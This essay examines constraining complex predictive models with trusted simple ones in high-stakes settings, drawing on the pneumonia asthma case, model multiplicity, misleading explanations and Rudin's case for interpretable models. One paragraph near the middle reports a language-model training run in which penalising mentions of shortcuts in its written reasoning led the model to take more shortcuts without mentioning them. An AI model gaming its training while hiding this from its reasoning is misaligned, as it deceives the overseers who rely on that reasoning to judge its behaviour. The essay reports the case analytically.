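# Using a trusted simple model to constrain a complex one in high-stakes prediction

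## Why an accurate prediction may still be unsafe to act on

A predictive model takes facts about a case and estimates something not yet known, such as whether a patient will die or a borrower will repay. Some models, such as a points score or a handful of if-then rules, are short enough to work out on paper. Others combine hundreds or millions of fitted numbers. These sometimes predict better, but nobody can follow their calculation from the facts to the answer. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box when it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or when its owner keeps it secret. Hospitals, courts and lenders want the extra accuracy, but they have good reason to hesitate over a calculation they cannot check. One response is to keep a simple model with a good record and use it to constrain the complex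 one. A medical project of the 1990s shows why someone might want such a constraint. Its researchers built an accurate model for pneumonia patients and then declined to use it.

### Training and testing a model

A doctor who sees a patient with pneumonia has to choose between a hospital bed and antibiotics at home. Researchers studied whether a model could help by estimating each patient's chance of dying. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes their data, the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia who left 78 American hospitals between July 1987 and December 1988. For each patient, the researchers had 46 *inputs*, or features, including age, asthma and other illnesses, heart rate, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. They also had the *label*, the outcome the model is to predict, which was whether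 the patient died in hospital within 60 days. About 11% of the patients died.

The researchers split the records at random. They fitted their models to 9,847 cases, the *training data*, and tested the finished models on the other 4,352, the *held-out data*.

Fitting a model means searching for the one that makes the smallest errors on the training data. A *loss* function puts a number on each error, larger for worse predictions. In the notation of Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, training looks through a family of possible models *F* for the model *f* with the lowest average loss:

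$$\min_{f \in F} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}(f(x_i),\, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the inputs of patient *i*, $y_i$ for that patient's label, and *n* for the number of training cases. (Most methods add a term that discourages needless complexity.) A very flexible model can push this average close to zero by fitting quirks of the training records, which is called overfitting, so a low training loss is weak evidence that the model will do well on new patients. Performance on held-out data is better evidence. The simplest measure is *accuracy*, the share of cases the model classifies correctly. For models that output a risk score, researchers often report the AUC, or area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect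 ranking gives 1.

Training under a constraint changes the search. Only models that meet some stated condition remain candidates, however well the others fit:

$$\min_{f \in F} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}(f(x_i),\, y_i) \quad \text{subject to } f \in C$$

where *C* is the set of models that meet the condition. The condition might be, for instance, that changing "asthma" from no to yes, with every other input the same, never lowers the predicted risk. A hard constraint holds on every input that it covers. A soft constraint adds a penalty to the loss for each breach, so training may still accept some breaches in exchange for a better fit. Either way the constraint supplies knowledge that the records lack or contradict. On asthma, the pneumonia records did contradict what doctors knew.

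### The asthma rule

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which pass the inputs through layers of weighted sums, but their lead is easy to overstate. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) look back on the project after twenty years and report an AUC of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that turns one weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Those two figures come from a different, smaller group of patients. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) trained the models on 1,601 of these patients and tested them on 686. The outcome they predicted included severe complications and some intensive-care admissions as well as death. Logistic regression had scored 0.829 there with half the training cases, so its 0.77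 probably reflects a poor fit, which Cooper and colleagues suspect came from the way it selected variables. A set of learned rules scored 0.851, which was not significantly different from the network's 0.863.

On the 14,199 hospital records, the network outscored logistic regression by about 0.02. Cooper and colleagues (1997) instead measured the share of deaths among patients whom a model predicted would survive, and found that their eight models differed by no more than one percentage point. The network's gain was modest, but in a disease this common that can matter a lot.

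One of the rival methods produced readable if-then rules, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. Doctors believe the opposite, but the rule matched the records. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually admitted such patients straight to intensive care, and that the treatment worked well enough to bring their death rate below the average. They give no counts of intensive-care admissions to support this, and *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), whose authors later edited a model of the same data with a physician, offers it only as a possible explanation. The pattern itself is better supported, since it appeared in the rule learner, the logistic regression and a much later model.

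The rule was harmless as a description of the past, but the model was meant to help decide who gets a hospital bed. It would rate a patient with asthma as low risk, and the doctor might then send that patient home, where the patient would lose the care that had made the risk low.

The researchers found this fault by reading the rules, not by examining the neural network, and inferred that a network fitted to the same kind of records had learned it too. The 2015 paper calls this certain, while Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, calls it probable. Neither reports testing the network. A test for asthma would have been easy, since one can switch that single input on and off and compare the outputs, but someone has to suspect asthma first.

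The team also knew they could repair the network by training it without the asthma patients, removing the asthma input, or relabelling the asthma patients as deaths. They rejected the network anyway because they could not tell what else needed repair. For example, it might have rated pregnancy as protective because pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment. The team used logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single negative weight that they could change to zero or a positive number.

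Later work supports the worry about undiscovered faults. Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the same 14,199 records. The model adds up one curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs, each of which a person can inspect as a graph. Its AUC was 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a black box that averages many decision trees. The graphs showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for patients with a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

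### Why the held-out test missed the fault

The held-out patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, and the same doctors had treated them. Held-out patients with asthma had also received intensive care, and most had survived. "Low risk" was therefore the correct prediction for them, and it counted as correct in the test.

Suppose that pneumonia patients with asthma die at a rate of 5% when they go to intensive care and 25% when they stay at home, and that nearly all of them in the records went to intensive care. A model that gives them a 5% risk will be almost perfectly accurate on held-out data, but if a doctor relies on it and sends them home, their risk will be five times higher than predicted. This happens because the model estimates the chance of death given a patient's findings and the care that hospitals were then giving, while the doctor needs the chance of death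 given the same findings and treatment at home.

Cooper and colleagues stated in 1997 that their approach assumed a hospital patient with a very low probability of death would also have had a very low probability of death at home. They needed this assumption because their records included no outpatients, but it appears to fail for patients with asthma. Ideal data would have come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home, but they judged such a trial unethical because some severely ill people would have been sent home. They concluded that high predictive accuracy is probably necessary for a useful decision aid, but not sufficient.

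More records of the same kind would not have helped. The network's error rate stopped falling noticeably after about 3,000 training cases, and a database ten times the size would have contained the same pattern. Correcting a model can even lower its test score. *Interpretability, Then What?* describes a physician who wanted to correct a model that gave patients over 100 the same risk as people about thirty years younger. Raising their predicted risk lowered accuracy by 0.0004 on a sample of 5,000 patients, because two survivors were now misclassified. The team still made the change because they were concerned that very old patients would otherwise miss care.

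Caruana adds that the unrepaired model would be good for a health insurer. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under ordinary care, and for that purpose the low risk it predicts for patients with asthma is correct. The model is still dangerous for another use, although its held-out score is the same.

### What high stakes add

Rudin calls predictions "high-stakes" when they "deeply impact human lives". Her examples include people wrongly denied parole and pollution models that rated highly polluted air as safe to breathe. Errors in such settings are harmful, and some are usually much worse than others. A pneumonia patient wrongly sent home may die, whereas one admitted unnecessarily loses some comfort and costs the hospital money.

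Plain accuracy counts the two errors alike. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, measured the consequences on the 4,352 held-out pneumonia patients, of whom 451 had died. They built a series of rule sets, each to minimise a weighted cost:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{r \times (\text{deaths labelled low risk}) + (\text{survivors labelled high risk})}{\text{all patients}}$$

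The ratio *r* sets how many needless alarms one missed death is worth. Four of their rule sets show the effect of raising it:

| Cost ratio *r* | Accuracy | Deaths labelled low risk (of 451) | Share of patients labelled low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.9% | 422 | 98.9% |
| 10 | 73.6% | 88 | 67.2% |
| 30 | 44.6% | 15 | 34.9% |
| 80 | 16.9% | 1 | 6.6% |

The most accurate rule set is close to useless because it labels nearly everybody low risk. Predicting survival for every patient would have been 89.6% accurate. The clinicians on the project wanted at most about one death per hundred patients labelled low risk, and the first rule set to meet this standard was right about only 44.6% of all patients. If one missed death counts as much as thirty needless alarms, the weighted error per patient is 2.91 for the most accurate rule set and 0.65 for the one that met the clinicians' standard.

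However, weighting the errors does not fix the asthma fault, because the formula can only weigh errors that appear as errors in the records. A "low risk" prediction for an asthma patient who survived in intensive care counts as correct at any value of *r*.

Some errors also cannot be undone. A shop can adjust after recommending the wrong book, but a hospital that discovers a fault through patients' deaths has learned about it too late for those patients, so the evidence has to come before the model goes into use. Holding a model back can also cost money. Cooper and colleagues estimated in 2005 that their network would have sent 394 of 686 test patients home, compared with the 280 doctors had sent, with five severe outcomes in each group. Across American emergency departments, the reduction in admissions would save about $1.5 billion a year. But 132 of those 394 patients had been in hospital,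 and the estimate assumes, as in 1997, that they would have done as well at home.

Using a model can also change the data later used to judge or retrain it. Doctors' judgement had already had a similar effect with asthma. Doctors thought patients with asthma were in danger and treated them accordingly, which produced records in which asthma looks safe. If hospitals then sent these patients home on a model's advice, the model's old held-out score would have been measured under a pattern of care that no longer existed. This is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is used on. Retraining can also go wrong after a correct prediction. If a model correctly flagged a group as high risk and intensive care saved most of them, the next records would show that group doing well, and a model retrained on those records might rate the group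 as safe.

A model's score on held-out data does not show how patients will fare once doctors use it. A randomized trial can measure this. Cooper and colleagues proposed one in 1997 that would give the decision aid to a random half of the clinicians and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other clinicians' patients. Such trials are feasible. The 2005 paper cites one with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which clinicians who could see a mortality model's output used fewer hospital resources without harm to patients. But these trials are slow and expensive, and a result for one model does not automatically apply to its successor.

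Simple models have had more time to build up such evidence. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) presents a rule that sorts patients into five risk classes. The rule's developers derived it from data on 14,199 inpatients, then checked it on 38,039 other inpatients and another 2,287 patients, some of them outpatients. This record would be a stronger reason to trust a simple model than its simplicity, since the project's logistic regression was also simple and had the asthma fault. The proposal is to keep a simple model that already has evidence of reliability on a stated range of cases, and to use it to constrain the complex model. In the strictest version, the complex model must be right on every case that the simple model got right.

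## Why trust is harder to establish as models grow more complex

Constraining a complex model with a simple one is worthwhile only if the complex model is hard to trust on its own. It usually is, more because its reliability is hard to demonstrate than because of how often it fails.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude of the user: doctors trust a model when they are willing to act on its predictions. Trustworthiness is a property of the model. A trustworthy model does well enough, on the cases where people will use it, to deserve that attitude. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, write the difference as two functions. For a black box $B$ and an explanation $E$ of how it works,

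$$\mathcal{O}(E) = \mathbb{I}[\text{the user trusts } B \text{ after seeing } E], \qquad \mathcal{O}^*(B) = \mathbb{I}[B \text{ is trustworthy}]$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. They call an explanation misleading when the two values differ. An explanation can therefore mislead by making people distrust a good model as well as by making them trust a bad one.

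People often trust systems that aren't trustworthy. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, mention lawyers who relied on AI output and unwittingly submitted fabricated precedents. Conversely, if the asthma pattern had been the pneumonia network's only fault, repairing it would have made the network trustworthy, but its developers would still have lacked the evidence to trust it. Such evidence is harder to get as models grow more complex.

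### Following the calculation

Logistic regression gives each input one weight. Asthma changes the score by the same amount whatever the patient's age or blood pressure, so a doctor can check what the model has learned about asthma by reading one number. In a neural network, the effect of asthma may depend on every other input. It could lower the predicted risk for young patients and raise it for old ones, so testing the network on young patients does not show how asthma affects its predictions for old ones. Even if each of the 46 inputs in the pneumonia project had only two possible values, there would be $2^{46}$, or about 70 trillion, combinations to test. Combining inputs in this way also lets a network fit patterns that logistic regression misses, so what makes it more accurate often makes it harder to understand.

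Obscurity also causes trouble in daily use. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, which needs more than 130 entries about each defendant. If the people typing them in get 1% wrong, at random, the chance of at least one error on a form is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$$

and a defendant who cannot see the formula cannot tell whether the error mattered. Rudin adds that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and that many judges may not know this. Judges have to combine the score with the facts of the crime themselves, which is hard to do sensibly without knowing what the score already includes.

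Readability is a matter of degree, and some models that researchers call readable may be hard to check in practice, even though they can be drawn. The readable pneumonia model of 2015 belongs to a family that shows the joint effect of two inputs as a contour map. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that in practice these maps are so irregular that practitioners cannot compare them with what they know about the subject. Koike's alternative restricts each map to a single smooth hill. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard models that add up one curve per input, and its accuracy came close to that of models with unrestricted maps.

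### Equally accurate models that disagree

Training searches for the model with the lowest average loss, but many other models usually come very close. If $L(f)$ is the average loss of model $f$, $f^*$ is the best model in the family $F$, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance, the near-best models are

$$R_\epsilon = \{ f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon \}$$

Researchers call the set of about equally accurate models for a task the Rashomon set, after a film in which several people give incompatible accounts of the same crime. In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) use the title term for cases where equally accurate models differ in their internal workings or predictions. They ask how a lender could justify turning down an applicant whom an equally accurate model would have accepted, since accuracy gives no reason to prefer either model.

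Marx, Du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measure the problem in two ways. Both start from a baseline model $f_0$ and count the cases, out of $n$, on which near-best rivals contradict it:

$$\text{discrepancy} = \max_{f \in R_\epsilon} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}[f(x_i) \ne f_0(x_i)], \qquad \text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{f \in R_\epsilon} \mathbb{I}[f(x_i) \ne f_0(x_i)]$$

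Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if a single rival model replaced the baseline. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one rival. In data about reoffending, discrepancy was 17% and ambiguity was 44% for rivals within 1% of the best model's accuracy. In a related dataset on violent reoffending, predictions depended on the choice of model for 72.9% of African-American defendants but 37.2% of white defendants.

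All of these models were linear, so simple models have the problem too, but Black and colleagues expect it to grow with complexity. Although a flexible method can on average come closer to the best possible predictor, each model it produces depends more on chance, such as which records were in the training data or which random numbers set the starting weights. Statisticians call this sensitivity variance. When variance is high, models that differ only in these chance details contradict each other more often. Black and colleagues accept that models must converge as they approach the best possible predictor, but argue that real models are too far from it for this to help.

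Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 neural networks on medical images for *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. For each combination of dataset and network design, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The share of images on which the 50 did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. The held-out test sets were often too small to identify the best network. The ultrasound test set had 156 images, and the best network of one design misclassified 9.6% of them. Under the main statistical test, which is conservative, another network would have needed an error rate of 21.8% to count as worse. A second statistical test, which uses only the images where two networks differ, separated more of the networks but always left some that it could not distinguish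 from the best.

Lockfisch and colleagues also compared a network of 5.3 million fitted numbers with one of 19.5 million. On two of the five datasets, the larger network was 4.4 percentage points more accurate, and the share of images on which all 50 copies agreed rose by 9.9 and 12.8 points. On the other three, accuracy and agreement changed little. They conclude that added capacity reduces disagreement when it improves accuracy, contrary to what Black and colleagues expected. However, both networks were already very large for the amount of data, so the comparison is weak evidence of what happens when a hospital or court replaces a simple points score with a neural network.

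In a case study from Catalonia, similarly accurate models disagreed much less than they could have. Prisons there have used a logistic regression called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will return to prison after release. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 alternative points scores with similar accuracy. Two scores picked at random gave the same answer for 91% of people released in 2019, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. If $r$ of $K$ models are wrong about a person, $r(K-r)$ pairs of models disagree about that person, and total disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread evenly across people. With 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of people, roughly the error rate of Singh and Castillo's basic points score, random pairs could disagree on as many as 46% of people. The actual figure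 was 9% because the scores tended to make mistakes on the same people. Disagreements clustered around the cut-off between low and high risk.

Singh and Castillo suggest that constraints may be part of the reason. Every score had to follow the rule that adverse history never lowers the risk and progress in rehabilitation never raises it. They did not rerun the search without that rule, so this remains a guess. If it is right, a constraint taken from a trusted model could not only prevent particular errors but also reduce the number of competing models and make an individual's prediction depend less on chance differences in training.

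Comparing models only by their yes-or-no answers can hide disagreement about the risk. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an artificial example in which two models classify all 400 cases identically, but one puts a case's risk at 9.3% and the other puts it at 40.0%. In forecasting, such disagreement seems to be normal. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) reports that on most datasets, at almost every point of the forecast, some pair of near-best models differed by more than half of the best model's average error.

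Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. Lockfisch and colleagues found chest X-rays that their networks consistently misclassified. A hundred neural networks fitted to the pneumonia records might likewise all have treated asthma as protective.

### Explanations that misdescribe the model

People who cannot follow a black box might be able to follow a simpler description of it. In much of this literature, an "explanation" is a second, readable model that imitates the black box, and its *fidelity* is the share of cases on which the two give the same answer. Rudin objects that an explanation with 90% fidelity is wrong about the black box in 10% of cases, and that users do not know which cases those are.

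Higher fidelity does not solve the problem. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with an example in which two inputs always have the same value, as race and neighbourhood would in a perfectly segregated city. A black box that uses only race and an explanation that uses only neighbourhood will match on every resident. Fidelity is then 100%, but the explanation hides the model's use of race, which is what a judge would most want to know. Their predictions could differ only if people moved and the city was no longer perfectly segregated.

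A simple model fitted to a complex one's output can also suggest that the complex model uses an input it ignores. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model relied on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, except through its correlation with age and criminal history, and that one model can closely imitate another's output without using the same inputs.

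Lakkaraju and Bastani then measured how much such explanations can sway people. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should and should not use. The students most wanted it to ignore race and gender and to consider earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the other two. They trained it on records of about 32,000 defendants, and it predicted about 83% of held-out cases correctly. They wrote three high-fidelity explanations of the model and showed 41 of the students either the model itself or one of the explanations, chosen at random. Each student said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

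| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions earlier jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The model was the same in every row, and the researchers had warned the students that the explanations described only correlations. With 41 people in four groups, each percentage is based on about ten answers, but a gap between 9% and 88% is too large to put down to chance. Because the researchers designed these explanations to mislead, we can't infer from the study how often ordinary ones do. The study also measured trustworthiness by whether students who could read the whole model would deploy it, which is a reasonable test for the use of race in bail decisions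 but would be a poor one for a fault that readers have no reason to suspect.

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which raises a similar problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from the model's safety card: the run was small and did not feed into any released model, signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning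 would have thought its behaviour was improving while it got worse. The bail explanations failed for a related reason, because an explanation selected for looking acceptable is no longer good evidence about the model.

### Rudin's case for using interpretable models outright

Rudin concludes that people should stop trying to explain black boxes in high-stakes settings and use models they can read. By an *interpretable* model Rudin usually means one whose form its developers have restricted, so that it is useful to someone or obeys known facts about the subject. The argument runs roughly as follows:

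1. People making high-stakes decisions need to know what a model computes, so that they can find its faults and combine its output with facts it lacks.
2. A separate explanation of a black box cannot reliably tell them, because it may be wrong about the model or leave out too much.
3. An interpretable model needs no separate explanation. What people read is what it computes.
4. Where the inputs are structured and meaningful, as in a patient's chart or a criminal record, an interpretable model can usually be about as accurate as a black box.
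5. So in these settings a black box gives up something people need and offers little in return.

The bail study and the argument about fidelity support the premise about explanations. Rudin adds the example of *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of a picture that affected an image classifier's answer. For one photograph, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same. They showed where the relevant pixels were but not what the network did with them.

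Rudin argues that readable models can end up more accurate because they help people repair the data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Much larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding false assumptions about how the data had arisen, and reprocessing the data. Rudin also reports that three rules using only age and number of past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. Companies still sell black boxes because few customers would pay for each use of three published rules.

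Rudin allows that some high-stakes task might need a complete black box, but had not encountered one at the time of writing. Critics can accept most of Rudin's argument and still reject its conclusion if they believe that black boxes are more accurate than Rudin thinks, or that people do not need to know what a model computes.

### What interpretable models cost in accuracy

In the Catalan study, Singh and Castillo compared RisCanvi, CatBoost and their own points score on 1,881 people released in 2019. An outside audit had recommended replacing RisCanvi with CatBoost, a method whose models add up many decision trees and are far too large to read. CatBoost had a balanced accuracy of 70.7%, the points score 70.0% and RisCanvi 55.3%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on people who returned to prison and its accuracy on those who did not. CatBoost had led the points score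 by 2.3 percentage points on the training data, so most of its advantage disappeared on later cases. The big improvement over RisCanvi came with up-to-date labels and a training set about ten times the size of RisCanvi's, which fits Rudin's experience with the electrical grid.

Other comparisons are less favourable. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common outcomes equal weight. I compare the better of two old readable methods, logistic regression and a single decision tree, with the best of three black boxes.

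The black box led by 0.015 to 0.042 on five of the datasets, by 0.098 on another and by 0.190 on the last. Rudin has objected to such comparisons, asking whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. The objection has some force here because a newer kind of neural network, presented in *XNNTab* and built to be interpretable, cut the largest gap from 0.190 to 0.004 and the next largest from 0.098 to 0.064. It is unclear whether a doctor or judge could check such a network, and Koike's complaint about irregular contour maps is a reason for some caution.

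Reviews from the past two years have narrowed, but not settled, the dispute over whether readable models are less accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites two comparisons. In one, covering 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, black boxes were more accurate than readable models, but by a limited margin. The other, on public policy problems, found no direct trade-off between accuracy and readability. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that models that add up one curve per input remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when the dataset is small.

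*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that search for very compact models took significantly longer to train. Singh and Castillo gave their solver four hours for each of ten runs, and it never proved that it had found the best score. The long computing time seems a minor drawback for a model that a prison service will use for years.

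For tables of meaningful inputs, Rudin's premise describes fairly well what usually happens. But it is a poor guide to any particular dataset, where the loss of accuracy may be negligible or severe, and developers can find out only by building both kinds of model. For images, Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains, but holds that developers can build some forms of interpretability into such networks without losing accuracy.

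### A tested record as grounds for trust

The other reply to Rudin is that people don't need to know what a model computes. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had seen what it did for patients. On this view, people should likewise trust a model because it has performed well in tests that resemble its use. Reading its formula gives at best indirect evidence of that performance, and people can miss flaws in a formula they read.

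RisCanvi is a logistic regression, one of the more readable kinds of model, and prisons had relied on it for more than 15 years. Yet in Singh and Castillo's test, it missed 84% of the people who went back to prison. Its long use had not produced a record of how well it predicted, partly because the prison service did not regularly check who had returned.

Some advocates of interpretability now also ask that interpretations be tested. Sanchez and Yu propose five levels of evidence for grading interpretation methods. The lowest requires, among other things, that the underlying model predict well on several measures and within important subgroups. The highest requires that an interpretation lead to a new experiment or intervention whose result confirms it. In one of their examples, researchers mixed gene interactions that a model had picked out with random controls, and heart specialists reviewed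 them without knowing which were which. This tests whether an interpretation is wrong, which the students in the bail study had little means of doing.

I think the tested record is the better ground for trust, but it is expensive to build.

 If a model makes no serious error in $n$ independent cases, the highest true error rate $p$ still compatible with that record, at the usual 95% level, satisfies

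$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A model that makes no serious errors in 300 test cases could still make one in every hundred cases. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 cases without a serious error. The cases would also have to represent the people the model will be used on, so hospital patients would be unsuitable for testing a model that predicts who can safely stay at home.

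A track record also applies only to the particular model that was tested. When developers retrain a network, the new version may be just as accurate as the old one and still give different predictions for many individuals, as Lockfisch and colleagues found when they changed only the random starting weights. Testers then have to show again that the new version handles the cases that mattered.

People can learn what to test by reading a model, as they did from the readable rule about asthma, even if reading cannot replace testing. A simple model with a tested record also comes with a list of cases it is known to get right, and anyone can run a complex model on the same cases.

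## What makes a simple model trusted

A trusted model has two parts, a rule and a region of reliability. The rule $g$ gives an answer for each case. The region $R$ is the range of cases on which evidence shows that the rule does well. The evidence has to support the claim

$$\Pr\big(g(x) = y \mid x \in R\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $x$ stands for the inputs of a case, $y$ for its true outcome, and $\alpha$ for the error rate that users are willing to accept. ("Trusted" here means that the rule deserves trust on $R$, not merely that people rely on it.) The claim is about the share of correct answers, so the rule may still be wrong about some cases inside $R$. People must also be able to tell whether a case belongs to $R$ before they know its outcome. "Patients under 60 with normal blood pressure" could be a region of reliability, but "the patients the rule gets right" could not.

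### Where the evidence comes from

A rule's long record of use is evidence for trusting it if someone has compared its predictions with what happened. The Catalan prison service did not regularly make this comparison for RisCanvi.

Prospective testing is more demanding because developers fix the rule before they collect new cases, so they cannot adjust it to fit them. The rule that sorts pneumonia patients into five risk classes passed a similar test on patients whose records were not used to derive it.

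Established science can support a rule even in cases nobody has tested. Arithmetic guarantees that a flight's arrival time is its departure time plus its duration, including on routes that open next year. But the guarantee depends on how the dataset records time. *Conformance Constraint Discovery* (Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) describes a flight dataset that gives times of day without arrival dates, so the sum is wrong for every flight that lands after midnight, and the rule is reliable only for daytime flights.

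Some rules are also short enough to check by reading. Rudin and Carlson print a score called 2HELPS2B, which predicts seizures in intensive-care patients. It gives one or two points for each of six findings, five from a recording of brain waves and one for an earlier seizure. A neurologist can confirm in a minute that all six are known risk factors and that each raises the score, but would need patient data to check the 50% risk that the score's table gives for three points. A rearrest score that Rudin prints has the same percentages in its table (11.9, 26.9, 50.0, 73.1, 88.1 and 95.3), because both tables come from putting whole numbers into the logistic regression formula.

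Simplicity alone does not make a model trusted. A rule's shortness makes it possible to check, but someone still has to check it against medical knowledge or outcomes. The Burgess parole model of 1928, one of the oldest points scores, was simple enough to work out by hand, but Rudin notes that it gave people points towards a predicted violation for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant".

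Simplicity does have a more limited benefit, which Rudin and Carlson state as a theorem. If developers choose a model from a finite family of $|F|$ candidates by fitting it to $n$ training cases, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\log|F| + \log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

There are $21^{10}$ possible points scores with ten inputs, each weighted by a whole number from −10 to 10. With 10,000 training cases and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is about 0.04 for these scores, but with a thousand inputs it is 0.39. A simple score's training error is therefore close to its true error, but both may be high. A score that is wrong on 45% of its training cases is guaranteed to be wrong on no more than about 49% of new ones. The theorem also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training cases, which often fails when people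 use a rule in a new place.

### Testing the definition on hard cases

Suppose a hospital adopts, unchanged, a seizure score tested at another hospital, whose patients may differ from its own. The testing hospital might have recorded brain waves only when doctors suspected seizures, while the new hospital records them for everyone in intensive care. Seizures would then be rarer at the new hospital, perhaps at every level of the score. If the odds were a quarter of what they had been, a score of three would mean a 20% risk instead of 50%, though the score might still rank patients in the right order.

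Under the definition, the second hospital's patients lie outside the region of reliability until someone tests the score on them or gives a good reason why the difference does not matter. Complex models also have this problem, and it may be worse for them. Rudin cites a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned from the word "portable" printed on some images, which indicated the type of machine. A points score cannot learn from a word that is not among its inputs.

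A rule can also do well on average and badly for one group. For example, a rule tested on 500 younger and 500 older patients might be right for 480 of the younger patients (96%) and 350 of the older ones (70%), giving an overall accuracy of 83%. That overall figure depends on the mix of patients. In a hospital where 90% of patients are older, the same rule's accuracy would be about 72.6%. If users need at least 90% accuracy, the rule is a trusted model only for younger patients.

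A rule that people trust only from habit does not meet the definition, because nobody can say in which cases it is reliable or give evidence for it. RisCanvi was in this position until researchers tested it. Such a rule may turn out to be good, but until someone has tested it, forcing a complex model to agree with it could copy old mistakes into a new system.

### The 2018 wildfire readings

During the California wildfires of 2018, a black box displaced a trusted source of air quality readings. According to Rudin, people who looked up air quality on Google saw a reading from BreezoMeter, a company with a proprietary machine-learning model. The reading described the air as "good – ideal air quality for outdoor activities" while people were reporting ash on their cars. Rudin argues that the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) free and "vigorously-tested" air quality index would have given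 a reliable result. Rudin and Carlson also describe the case and add that Google had replaced the EPA index with BreezoMeter's model.

The two accounts share an author and cite the same *Sacramento Bee* article of 7 August 2018, so they are effectively one source. Other reports from that week confirm the smoke. *Ack! Distant fires leave California's capital city in a haze* (Ronayne, 2018) described two weeks of haze in Sacramento, with ash on cars and summer campers kept indoors. Michigan Public (2018) reported that air districts around California were telling people to stay inside with their windows shut.

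It is less certain how bad the air was. Rudin says that other models rated it as dangerously bad, but KFF Health News' *Smoke-Filled Snapshot* gives about 130 as the worst official reading in the Sacramento region during the Carr Fire, which burned that July and August. That is far above 50, the upper limit for "good" air on the American index, but it is mainly a warning to children, older people and those with lung or heart disease. Officials suggest that people in general avoid prolonged outdoor activity above 150.

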